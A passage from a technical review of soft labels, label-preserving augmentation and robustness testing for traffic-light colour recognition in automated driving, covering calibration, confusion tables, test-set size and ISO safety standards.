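Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, proposed lowering the target's confidence automatically as the alteration grows. They took the idea from human vision: people still recognise an object when about half of it is hidden, but their accuracy falls quickly after that. For cropped pictures, the target probability of the correct class is

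p = 1 − (1 − p_min)(1 − v)^k

Here v is the visible share of the image, p_min is the accuracy of random guessing, and k sets the shape of the curve. With 100 classes and k = 2, a half-visible image gets a target of 75 per cent, and one that is a fifth visible gets 37 per cent. The other classes share the remaining probability equally. Liu and colleagues also tried using p as the image's weight, alone or with the soft target.

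On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, cropping much more aggressively with hard labels raised a ResNet-18 classifier's error by 2.19 percentage points. Soft targets and weights, with a crop distribution that favours mild crops, cut the error from 20.8 to 18.3 per cent. Ordinary label smoothing, which softens every target by the same amount, gave an error of 19.5 per cent. Combined with TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen alteration to each picture, the method also cut a larger network's expected calibration error from 4.86 to 1.76 per cent. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured over ten bands of confidence.

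Liu and colleagues tested crops and noise, but not colour changes. For lamps, the strength of the alteration is a poor guide to how doubtful the label is. A hue shift of −10 degrees leaves a green lamp at 160 degrees clearly green, but moves the amber lamp from 42.4 degrees into the gap next to red. The target should therefore depend on the resulting hue, as in the algorithm above. Spreading the remaining probability equally over the other classes is also unsuitable. If an orange lamp has a target of 0.6 for red, equal spreading gives green 0.13, as much as amber, although nobody would mistake the lamp for green. Liu and colleagues suggest a more suitable extension, in which the target for a mostly hidden truck would give more probability to other vehicles than to unrelated classes.

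Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, tested soft targets with all 14 types of alteration in TrivialAugment, including changes of colour and brightness. They set the target confidence in several ways, for example from studies of human vision or from an existing classifier's accuracy on altered pictures. They had no suitable human data for colour, so they used the classifier's accuracy for colour changes. A classifier can recognise a truck in the wrong colour, so its accuracy would be a misleading guide for traffic lights, whose labels depend on colour.

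Siedel and colleagues found that softening the targets helped with individual types of alteration, but not when they used many types together. The strongest softening reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 80.2 to 79.7 per cent, and accuracy on pictures with noise, blur and similar faults from 62.6 to 60.0 per cent. They also found no benefit from lowering weights, which had helped in the earlier study. They recommend soft targets only when one kind of alteration dominates.

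This is a good reason not to soften the label of every altered image, but it is weaker evidence about lamps that have changed colour, because their labels are false and not just harder to confirm. Part of the trouble may come from combining alterations. When several soft alterations affected one picture, Siedel and colleagues multiplied the confidences, so three values of 0.8 gave 0.51. Measuring the lamp once, after all the alterations, avoids multiplying confidences.

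### Searching for alterations that keep the label

Instead of repairing labels afterwards, software can search for strong alterations that leave the label true. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Auto-Augment with Label Preservation*, call their version LP-A3. It adjusts the pixels of a picture x to produce a new picture x′ that solves

maximise ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, subject to log F_y(x′) ≥ log F_y(x) − σ

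The term φ stands for the model's internal features, so the first part makes the new picture's features as different as possible from the original's. F_y is the model's probability for the correct label y, and σ is a small tolerance. If the model gives a red lamp a 98 per cent probability of being red and σ is 0.1, the altered lamp must get at least 89 per cent.

LP-A3 avoided some of the harm that standard augmentation caused on medical images. On photographs of skin conditions, a ResNet-18 reached 76.1 per cent accuracy without strong augmentation, 73.7 with RandAugment (a random mix of standard alterations) and 76.2 with LP-A3. In some images, RandAugment had changed the colour of the affected area or covered it. LP-A3 helped much more when labels were scarce, raising accuracy from 49.3 to 56.2 per cent with 400 labelled pictures from CIFAR-100.

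The search uses the model being trained to check whether the label is still true, which is a weakness for traffic lights. If that model recognises red mainly by the lamp's position at the top of the housing, the search may turn the lamp green and still satisfy the constraint. Training on that image would strengthen the model's reliance on position. A second constraint on the lamp's measured hue would prevent this.

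### Protecting the informative region

*KeepAugment* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) protects the part of a picture that matters most to the classifier. It calculates how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the score of the correct class, then adds up these values over rectangles. After altering the picture, it pastes back the original pixels of a rectangle chosen at random from the top 40 per cent. For augmentations that cut pieces out, the method cuts only from less important rectangles.

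The gains were small but consistent. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 77.6 to 78.0 per cent with AutoAugment, which uses a learned set of alterations. Calculating the importance values nearly doubled the training time, but using a smaller copy of each picture removed most of the extra time without losing accuracy.

In *IPF-RDA*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) question whether these importance values find the right pixels. They show mathematically that the values may barely change even when a small disturbance changes the predicted class. Their replacement, which runs once before training, finds the pixels where small changes cause a wrong prediction. It lowered error by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.1 to 2.7 on CIFAR-100. Alongside TrivialAugment on CIFAR-10, however, the improvement was less than 0.1 points.

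A traffic-light team doesn't need either method to find the lamp, because its annotators have already drawn a box around it. A randomly chosen important rectangle might also miss a lamp 3 pixels wide. But the box doesn't prevent visible seams. *KeepOriginalAugment* (2024) similarly criticises KeepAugment for creating a mismatch between the protected region and its surroundings.

The 2025 method also corrects the soft labels of CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. If the pasted part covers a quarter of the picture, its class gets a quarter of the label, even if the pasted part doesn't show the object. The correction mixes the labels by importance instead of area. Without it, pasting a large patch of sky from a picture of a green light into a picture of a red light could make the label partly green.

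### Letting uncertainty choose what to repaint

Röhrich, Gleißner and colleagues (2026), in *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest*, combine protected regions with a diffusion model, which can paint an entirely new scene around them. They train segmenters, models that assign a class to every pixel. Their method, published in June 2026, has five steps:

1. Train a segmenter on real images and calculate the entropy of its output at each pixel, H = −Σ p_k log p_k. Entropy is high when the model is unsure: an even split between two classes gives 0.69, and a split of 99 to 1 gives 0.06.
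2. Average the entropy over all the pixels of each class in the image. Starting with the most uncertain class, mark whole classes for protection until they cover at least 10 per cent of the image.
3. Have the diffusion model repaint everything else.
4. Paste the original pixels back into the protected regions, because the diffusion model slightly changes even the parts it is meant to leave alone.
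5. Continue training on the real and the repainted images, leaving all repainted pixels out of the loss.

The process can be repeated with the improved segmenter. Röhrich and colleagues measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, on a scale of 0 to 100. After three rounds, the score rose from 69.6 to 72.2 on a tenth of the Cityscapes street images, from 59.6 to 61.2 on a tenth of the BDD100K driving images, and from 60.3 to 64.0 on the UAVID aerial images. Rare classes gained most. On Cityscapes, the score for buses rose from 56.8 to 68.8 and for trains from 56.0 to 65.3. With all the Cityscapes training images, the average still rose from 75.5 to 77.7.

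Further tests on the smaller Cityscapes set show which steps mattered. These scores are for a single round:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Real images only | 69.6 |
| Protect the most confident classes, repaint the rest | 70.1 |
| Protect random classes, repaint the rest | 70.6 |
| Train on the uncertain regions without repainting | 70.1 |
| Repaint, but skip steps 4 and 5 | 69.1 |
| Full method | 71.7 |

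Choosing by uncertainty adds about one point over choosing at random. Without the two steps that protect the labels, training on repainted images is no better than training on real images alone. This is good evidence for leaving doubtful pixels out of the loss, at least in segmentation.

Cityscapes labels traffic lights without their state, so these results don't show whether the method helps a model recognise a light's colour. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty, so it is low when the model confidently mistakes amber for red. The method may therefore repaint the lamps most needed for training. A team could avoid this by always excluding lamps from repainting. The diffusion model takes about 6 seconds per image, so repainting 10,000 images would take one graphics processor about 17 hours.

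### When should the car stop?

Soft labels are useful only if the car can act on the resulting probabilities. Suppose that running a red light costs 1,000 times as much as a needless stop, and let r be the probability that the light is red. Driving on has an expected cost of 1,000r, and stopping has an expected cost of 1 − r. The car should stop when

1,000r > 1 − r, or r > 1/1001

That is about 0.1 per cent, so a car that simply acts on the most likely state would take far too many risks.

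The rule needs calibrated probabilities. As *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) explains, when a calibrated model gives a class a probability of 80 per cent, about 80 per cent of those cases should belong to that class. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 lamps a 0.05 per cent probability of being red, but 100 of them are red. The car drives past all 10,000, which counts as much as 100,000 needless stops. Stopping at every lamp would have caused only 9,900 needless stops.

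Current models still have error rates far above the 0.1 per cent threshold. The eight models that Bao and colleagues trained on their driving data had red–green confusion rates of 1.3 to 4.4 per cent. Such a model could still be safe if it gave a noticeable probability of red to every red lamp that it mistook for green. Expected calibration error is too coarse to check this, because even the improved figure of 1.76 per cent in Liu and colleagues' study is about 18 times the threshold. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.1 per cent of a group of lamps are red, a team needs about 3,000 independent examples with no red lamp among them.

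Developers can correct a model's calibration after training by adjusting its probabilities to match the frequencies in a separate set of images. Those images should be unaltered, because augmented data contain far more orange lamps than real roads do.

### Do soft labels cause needless braking?

One objection to soft labels is that they make a car brake for green lights, and this is a serious problem for ordinary label smoothing. If the software takes 10 per cent from the correct class and divides it equally among the other three, even a clear green lamp has a target of 3.3 per cent for red. That is 33 times the threshold, so a model that learned its targets exactly would stop the car at every green light.

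The algorithm above avoids this because clear green lamps keep their hard labels. Its soft labels apply only to colours between red and amber, where stopping is usually right, but braking hard for an amber light close to the junction can still cause a rear-end collision. Penalising needless stops more heavily raises the threshold. If the penalty for running a red light is only 100 times that for a needless stop, the car should stop when r exceeds about 1 per cent.

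Some systems use fixed priorities instead of probabilities. In *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025), the system follows the majority when several lights in view disagree. Without a clear majority, red takes priority over yellow, yellow over green, and green over off. But when the system combines successive frames, it gives green a higher weight than yellow. Fixed priorities are simple, but they treat a 1 per cent chance of red the same as a 40 per cent chance.

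There is little evidence on whether a driving system benefits from information about how reliable its perception is. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) trained software by trial and error to drive 150 metres in a simulator as fast as possible without hitting the vehicles ahead. They hid some vehicles from the software at random times. One version received no warning, while another received a signal identifying exactly which vehicles might be missing. The table compares the two versions on 60 test drives each, with changing faults.

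| Measure | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that were braking | 70% | 57% |
| Average length of a drive, in simulator steps | 3,818 | 2,516 |
| Average distance to the vehicle ahead | 38 m | 29 m |
| Completed drives | 58% | 33% |

The warning reduced braking, which supports the idea that information about uncertainty can make driving less hesitant. Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the informed version generally finishes faster while accounting for risks. But it completed far fewer drives. Most of its failures were probably collisions, because drives that run out of time last 7,500 steps, and many of those would have made its average drive much longer. Even with nothing hidden, it completed 10 percentage points fewer drives than the other version.

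The experiment used missing vehicles, not misread traffic lights, and its warnings were always correct, which no real estimate of uncertainty can match. It also compared only one selected model of each kind, so differences between training runs may explain part of the gap. A similar study with traffic lights would need to count needless stops and red-light violations separately, because a system that brakes less can look better while running more red lights.

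## How to test that a model is robust and still reads colour

A robust traffic-light model makes the same prediction when fog, glare or camera noise changes the picture but not the signal, but its prediction must still change when the lamp changes colour. Most robustness tests check only that predictions stay the same, so a model that doesn't use colour can pass them.

### Limits taken from human vision

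A robustness test needs a limit on how strongly it alters the pictures, because no model can read a lamp in a completely black image. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, base the limit on human performance. If a change does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the model's. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) had earlier tried this idea on one object detector in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*.

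The strength setting of an operation is a poor basis for the limit, because the same increase in brightness can make a dark picture clearer and a bright one harder to read. The 2022 study therefore measures how much visible information each altered picture has lost, using two existing scores. One is visual information fidelity (VIF), explained by Sheikh and Bovik, in *Image Information and Visual Quality*:

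VIF = information a viewer can extract from the altered picture / information a viewer can extract from the original

An exact copy scores 1. In Sheikh and Bovik's examples, a blurred picture scores 0.07, and one with higher contrast scores 1.10 because its details are easier to see. The other score, the visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR), is infinite when people cannot see the change at all. The visual change Δv is then

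- Δv = 0, if VSNR is infinite or VIF is above 1
- Δv = 1 − VIF, in all other cases

A visual change of 0 means no visible damage, and 1 means all the information is gone. The blurred picture has a visual change of 0.93.

Hu and colleagues define two requirements, each with its own limit:

- *Correctness preservation:* on altered pictures with Δv ≤ t_c, the model must be at least as accurate as on the originals.
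- *Prediction preservation:* on altered pictures with Δv ≤ t_p, the model must keep its original answer at least as often as it does on pictures with hardly any change.

Only the first requirement needs correct labels. As with *TigAug*'s metamorphic relations, a consistently wrong model can meet the second.

### Cars seen for a fifth of a second

To find the limits, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and participants chose between "car" and "not car". The short display makes the comparison with a model fairer because it gives people little time to reconsider what they saw.

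For each of eight alterations, the researchers altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures and had five people judge every original and every altered copy, which gave 80,000 answers in total. They sorted the pictures by visual change and set the limit where people's performance became significantly worse. The table gives the ImageNet limits.

| Alteration | Limit for correctness (t_c) | Limit for prediction (t_p) |
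|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| RGB change | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

An example elsewhere in the paper gives the brightness limits as 0.80 and 0.86. With either set of brightness limits, colour jitter has by far the lowest correctness limit. The limits also depend on the images. On the tiny images of CIFAR-10, the correctness limit for JPEG compression falls from 0.94 to 0.60.

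### What the models achieved

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers on six of the alterations, leaving out colour jitter and the RGB change. No model met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence.

That result sounds worse than it is for the ImageNet models. With Gaussian noise, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 99.53 to 99.08 per cent, a gap of 0.45 points with a standard error of 0.61. To pass, the upper end of the confidence interval has to be zero or less, and here it is

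0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 = 1.45 points

The model may well meet the requirement, but the test was too small to prove it. Some failures on CIFAR-10 were much clearer, such as one model's drop in accuracy from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent when the contrast changed.

Models can also rank differently on the two requirements. Under JPEG compression, one CIFAR-10 model came second of seven for correctness and last for prediction preservation. Its accuracy fell from 99.4 to 96.6 per cent, and it kept its original answer on only about 94 per cent of the altered pictures. In a car, such a model could switch back and forth between answers from frame to frame.

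*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a larger follow-up, collected answers from 7,718 people on 14 image alterations, including two that change colour. Participants chose among 16 kinds of object. The study averages performance over the whole range of visual change, from 0 to 1, instead of setting one limit. None of the 21 models matched human accuracy over the whole range of Gaussian noise, but three matched or beat people at keeping their answers consistent.

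Shen and colleagues also found that people reacted alike to four kinds of noise, and alike to five kinds of blur, so a team can test people on one kind from each group and reuse the result for the others. Reactions to the two colour alterations differed from each other and from reactions to every other alteration, so each needs its own experiment.

### From classifying to detecting

A traffic-light detector has to find the light and then read it. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, test the two steps separately, using the relation

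detection precision = localisation precision × classification precision for located objects

A model that meets the requirement for both steps also meets it for detection as a whole, but the reverse is not always true. The method needs only the boxes and labels that a detector produces, so a team can apply it to any detector without examining its internals.

Two person detectors show why it is useful to score finding and classifying separately. Both had an average precision of 0.39. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they met the requirements, the first scored 0.77 for finding people and 0.84 for classifying what it had found, while the second scored 0.81 and 0.73. Two traffic-light detectors with the same scores would have equal average precision, but the second would find lights more reliably and misread more of them.

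The experiments behind the method used only frost and brightness, according to its software instructions, *Download DecompoVision*. They say nothing about changes of hue.

### Why these limits do not apply to lamps

The participants answered whether they saw a car, which people can recognise in any colour. Their limits therefore allow changes that would turn a red lamp green, so the colour-jitter limit of 0.48 does not show how much jitter preserves the meaning of a traffic light.

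Zhang points out in *Evaluation of VIF* that VIF can only process greyscale pictures, so software has to remove the colour before calculating it. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) warns that any greyscale measure can rate visibly different colours as similar.

Δv can completely miss a change in a traffic light's colour. The red example pixel (230, 30, 25) and a darker green, (0, 134, 90), both have a grey value of 89, so replacing one with the other throughout a lamp leaves the greyscale picture unchanged and Δv at exactly 0. Prediction preservation would then require a model that predicted "red" for the original lamp to keep predicting "red" for the green one.

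A swap that also changes the lamp's brightness would barely change the measure either, because the measure describes the whole image. A lamp of 3 × 3 pixels covers 9 of the roughly 2.5 million pixels in a Waymo front-camera image.

The greyscale conversion also makes the limits of 0.48 and 0.87 hard to compare. Colour jitter changes hue and saturation as well as brightness and contrast, but the measure misses most of the colour change. A jittered picture with a score of 0.48 may therefore look far more altered than a brightened one with the same score. This makes the limit of 0.48 weak evidence that people tolerate colour changes poorly.

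### An experiment that would fit

Most of the design would carry over to traffic lights if people named the signal state and the researchers measured the lamp instead of the whole picture. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Collect real lamps of known state, with equal numbers of red, amber, green and off, by day and by night and in a range of sizes.
2. Apply the alterations used in training. Record each lamp's hue, saturation and brightness after the last step.
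3. Prepare two crops of each lamp, one with its housing and one that shows only the lamp and its halo.
4. Show each crop for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern. Ask for one of five answers: red, amber, green, off or "not a real signal". Show nobody two versions of the same lamp.
5. For each original state, find the hues at which people's answers become significantly different from their answers to the unaltered lamps.

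People need the fifth answer for purple lamps, which they would otherwise have to assign to a state at random. The crops without housings show what people can tell from colour alone, as did the single points of light in the experiment by Bullough and colleagues.

Participants should do this experiment on calibrated screens in a laboratory rather than through an online marketplace, because uncalibrated screens can differ by more than the few degrees of hue that separate red from amber. They should also take a colour-vision test, since about one man in twelve has some form of red–green deficiency. A second round without a time limit would be useful, because a driver usually has several seconds to look at a signal.

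An experiment with 5,000 answers would be enough. If the answers are spread evenly over hues between 0 and 60 degrees and grouped in steps of 3 degrees, each of the 20 steps has 250 answers, which gives the share of "amber" answers to within about 6 percentage points. The true margin is somewhat wider because answers from the same person are not independent.

The results would set three requirements. The model must keep its prediction where people still see the original state, and change it where most people see another state. Where people disagree, the model's probabilities should be close to the split in their answers. That split could also serve as soft labels in training.

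### Tests in which the answer should change

A model that predicts "red" for every picture satisfies prediction preservation, because its prediction never changes. Tests of colour reading therefore need pictures whose correct answer changes, as in the second metamorphic relation described earlier, or pictures that remove one of the cues. The table shows what to expect from a model that reads only colour and from one that reads only position.

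| Test | Reads colour | Reads position |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale picture, housing visible | accuracy collapses | accuracy barely changes |
| Colour picture, housing hidden | accuracy barely changes | accuracy collapses |
| Lamp's hue rotated in small steps | answer changes at the colour borders | answer stays the same |
| Top lamp recoloured from red to green | "green" | "red" |
| Horizontal light mirrored | state stays the same | red and green change places |

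*Greyscale input* is the quickest test, but a good model may still do fairly well on grey pictures with visible housings, because it uses position as a second cue. High accuracy there is a problem only if accuracy also drops sharply on colour pictures with the housing hidden. The test should randomly vary the brightness of the grey lamps, because the usual conversion gives typical reds, greens and ambers different grey values.

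A model's performance may collapse on grey pictures because they are unfamiliar, as with the robot models discussed earlier, so a collapse does not prove that the model reads colour either. A control picture in which everything except the lamp is grey can separate the two explanations. If the model does well on it, unfamiliar grey scenery did not cause the collapse.

A *hue sweep* gives the most detail. Software rotates the hue of one lamp through the whole colour wheel, keeping saturation and value fixed, and records the model's probabilities at each step. Steps of 5 degrees need 72 pictures per lamp, and steps of 1 degree are worthwhile between 0 and 60, where red meets amber. In the earlier example, real reds ended at 20 degrees and real ambers began at 35, so the prediction should change between those hues. If a model still predicts red at 42 degrees, it will misclassify ordinary amber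 lamps, a likely result of too much hue jitter. If the probabilities barely change across the sweep, the model isn't using hue.

The sweep also covers blues and purples, where no answer is correct. A model with only four outputs must still divide its probability among them, but a confident "green" for a violet lamp suggests that it will also be overconfident when a camera reproduces colours wrongly. The team should repeat the sweep at low saturation and low brightness, since a model may classify vivid lamps by colour but pale ones by position.

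The *colour against position* test shows whether the model relies on colour or position when the two disagree. The software recolours a lamp but leaves it where it is, without the flip that *TigAug* uses to keep red at the top. Mistakes are more dangerous when the bottom lamp has turned red, because a model that answers "green" instead of "red" could send the car into the junction. If the top lamp has turned green, "green" is the right answer for a real signal with green at the top, such as the one on Tipperary Hill. But a green lamp in the red position could also mean that the camera is faulty, so a team may reasonably prefer the model to assign some probability to red. The team should decide which behaviour it wants before running the test.

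*Horizontal housings* need to be tested on real photographs, some from countries that put red on the left and some from countries that put it on the right. Mirrored copies are easy to add, since the correct state of a round light stays the same when red moves to the other end.

Most of these tests use edited pictures, and a model may react to traces of the editing. To check for this, a team can apply the same cutting, recolouring and blending steps with a hue shift of zero. Any change in the model's answer is then due to the editing. Pictures of real single beacons at night are a further check, because they need no editing and the model can't use the lamp's position to work out its colour.

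### Red read as green

Mean average precision (mAP) does not show which of two states a model mistakes for the other. In this example, two models are tested on 10,000 lights, of which 5,000 are red, 4,700 green and 300 amber. Each model finds every light but misreads 100 of them, all red as green or green as red. The last row uses the earlier assumption that running a red light is as bad as 1,000 needless stops, and also assumes that the car acts on every reading.

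| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Red read as green | 10 | 90 |
| Green read as red | 90 | 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Share of red lights read as green | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Total cost, in needless stops | 10,090 | 90,010 |

Model B's errors are about nine times as serious, yet the two models would have almost the same mAP. A red light read as green counts as a miss for the red class and a false alarm for the green class, while a green light read as red counts as a miss for green and a false alarm for red. Averaging over the classes hides the difference between these two errors.

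A confusion table shows which light states the model mixes up. It has a row for each true state and a column for each predicted state, and each cell counts the lights with that combination. For a detector, it also needs a column for missed lights and a row for false detections. Red read as green is the most important cell, but red read as "off" matters too. In many US states, drivers must treat a dark signal as a stop sign, so a car that made this error might stop and then drive through the red light.

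Distant lamps, night scenes, horizontal housings and each camera model need their own tables in addition to an overall table, because a model that relies on a lamp's position rather than its colour can do well on the rest of the test set.

### How many lights are enough?

Suppose a model misreads a share p of red lights as green. The chance that it makes no such error on n independent red lights is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1 per cent and n = 3,000,

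0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0497

If a model makes no errors in 3,000 independent trials, its error rate is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because a model with a rate of 0.1 per cent or more would do this less than 5 per cent of the time. More generally, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate after n trials without an error is about 3/n. Establishing the same bound of 0.1 per cent takes about 4,750 trials if the model makes one error, and about 6,300 if it makes two.

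The team has to decide how many lights to test before it starts. If it keeps adding lights until the result is good enough, the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds. If it corrects the model after seeing the errors, it needs new lights for the next test.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A ten-second approach filmed at ten frames per second gives 100 frames of one light, so 3,000 frames may contain only 30 lights. If the model reads all 30 correctly, the upper bound on the share of lights it misreads is still 9.5 per cent. Altered copies of one photograph also count only once, though they can expose a weakness in the model.

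*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample requirement for a real-world test set of at least 2,200 frames. The number only illustrates how to word a requirement, but it would be too small here. Even if every frame showed a different red light and the model made no errors, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.14 per cent.

The rule also applies to each group separately. Splitting red lights by day and night, near and far, and vertical and horizontal makes eight groups, which at 3,000 each need 24,000 red lights. If 3 per cent of the lights in traffic are amber, a team needs about 100,000 lights to collect 3,000 ambers, so it will have to search for ambers deliberately.

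A rate of 0.1 per cent is still high for a single car. A car that meets ten red lights a day, or 3,650 a year, would misread three or four a year. Combining many frames with maps and other sensors can reduce that number, but testing single images cannot measure the reduction.

### What the safety standards ask

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) deal with such errors. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a system's specification or performance is insufficient. One example is a camera model that works as built but confuses red with amber. The standard requires training and test data to approximate the real world well, but gives no practical guidance on how to collect them. Simkin (2021) lists the title of its Annex D.2 as "Implications for Machine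 Learning".

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends this work and has a clause on data, but it sets no limit on hue shifts or any other alteration. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements, so each project has to make its own argument that its system is safe.

The British standards body BSI published *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example that lists the binding requirements. A developer must analyse its data for shortcomings that could violate a safety requirement, find their causes and specify countermeasures. Each data requirement must be traceable to a safety requirement on the AI system, and every test case needs pass and fail criteria.

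These rules also cover augmentation, because the life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800 treats altered images as part of the data set. Abbaspour and colleagues list accuracy, completeness and independence among the properties the data should have. Completeness includes covering plausible image disturbances, which is a reason to use augmentation. A hue shift that makes a label false violates accuracy. Splitting neighbouring video frames between the training and test sets violates independence, as would putting an altered copy of a training image in the test set.

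A hazard and operability study uses guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to look for faults. For traffic lights, "no" could point to a lack of amber lamps at night, "less" to a filter that rejects too many amber lamps, and "wrong" to red labels on lamps that clipping has turned yellow. To catch the last fault, the team can require every lamp labelled "red" to have a measured hue within the range of real red lamps after all alterations, and software can check this.

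In Hawkins's road-sign example, the developer adds artificial fog, glare and rain to fill gaps in the data, and people check random samples of the AI-generated images. A separate group, not involved in development, creates the final test data. Both precautions suit traffic lights, although a random sample can miss rare errors. If 1 per cent of lamps have false labels, a sample of 100 lamps has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them. Measuring the colour of every lamp takes little effort, so developers can do that too.

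The example's main requirement is an mAP of at least 0.90 in detecting stop signs, and Hawkins notes that the developer must justify how this one score reflects the separate safety requirements. The same requirement would not suit traffic lights, because Model A and Model B above would both pass. A better criterion would limit the share of red lights read as green, separately for each lighting condition and type of housing, and specify how many independent lights the test must contain.
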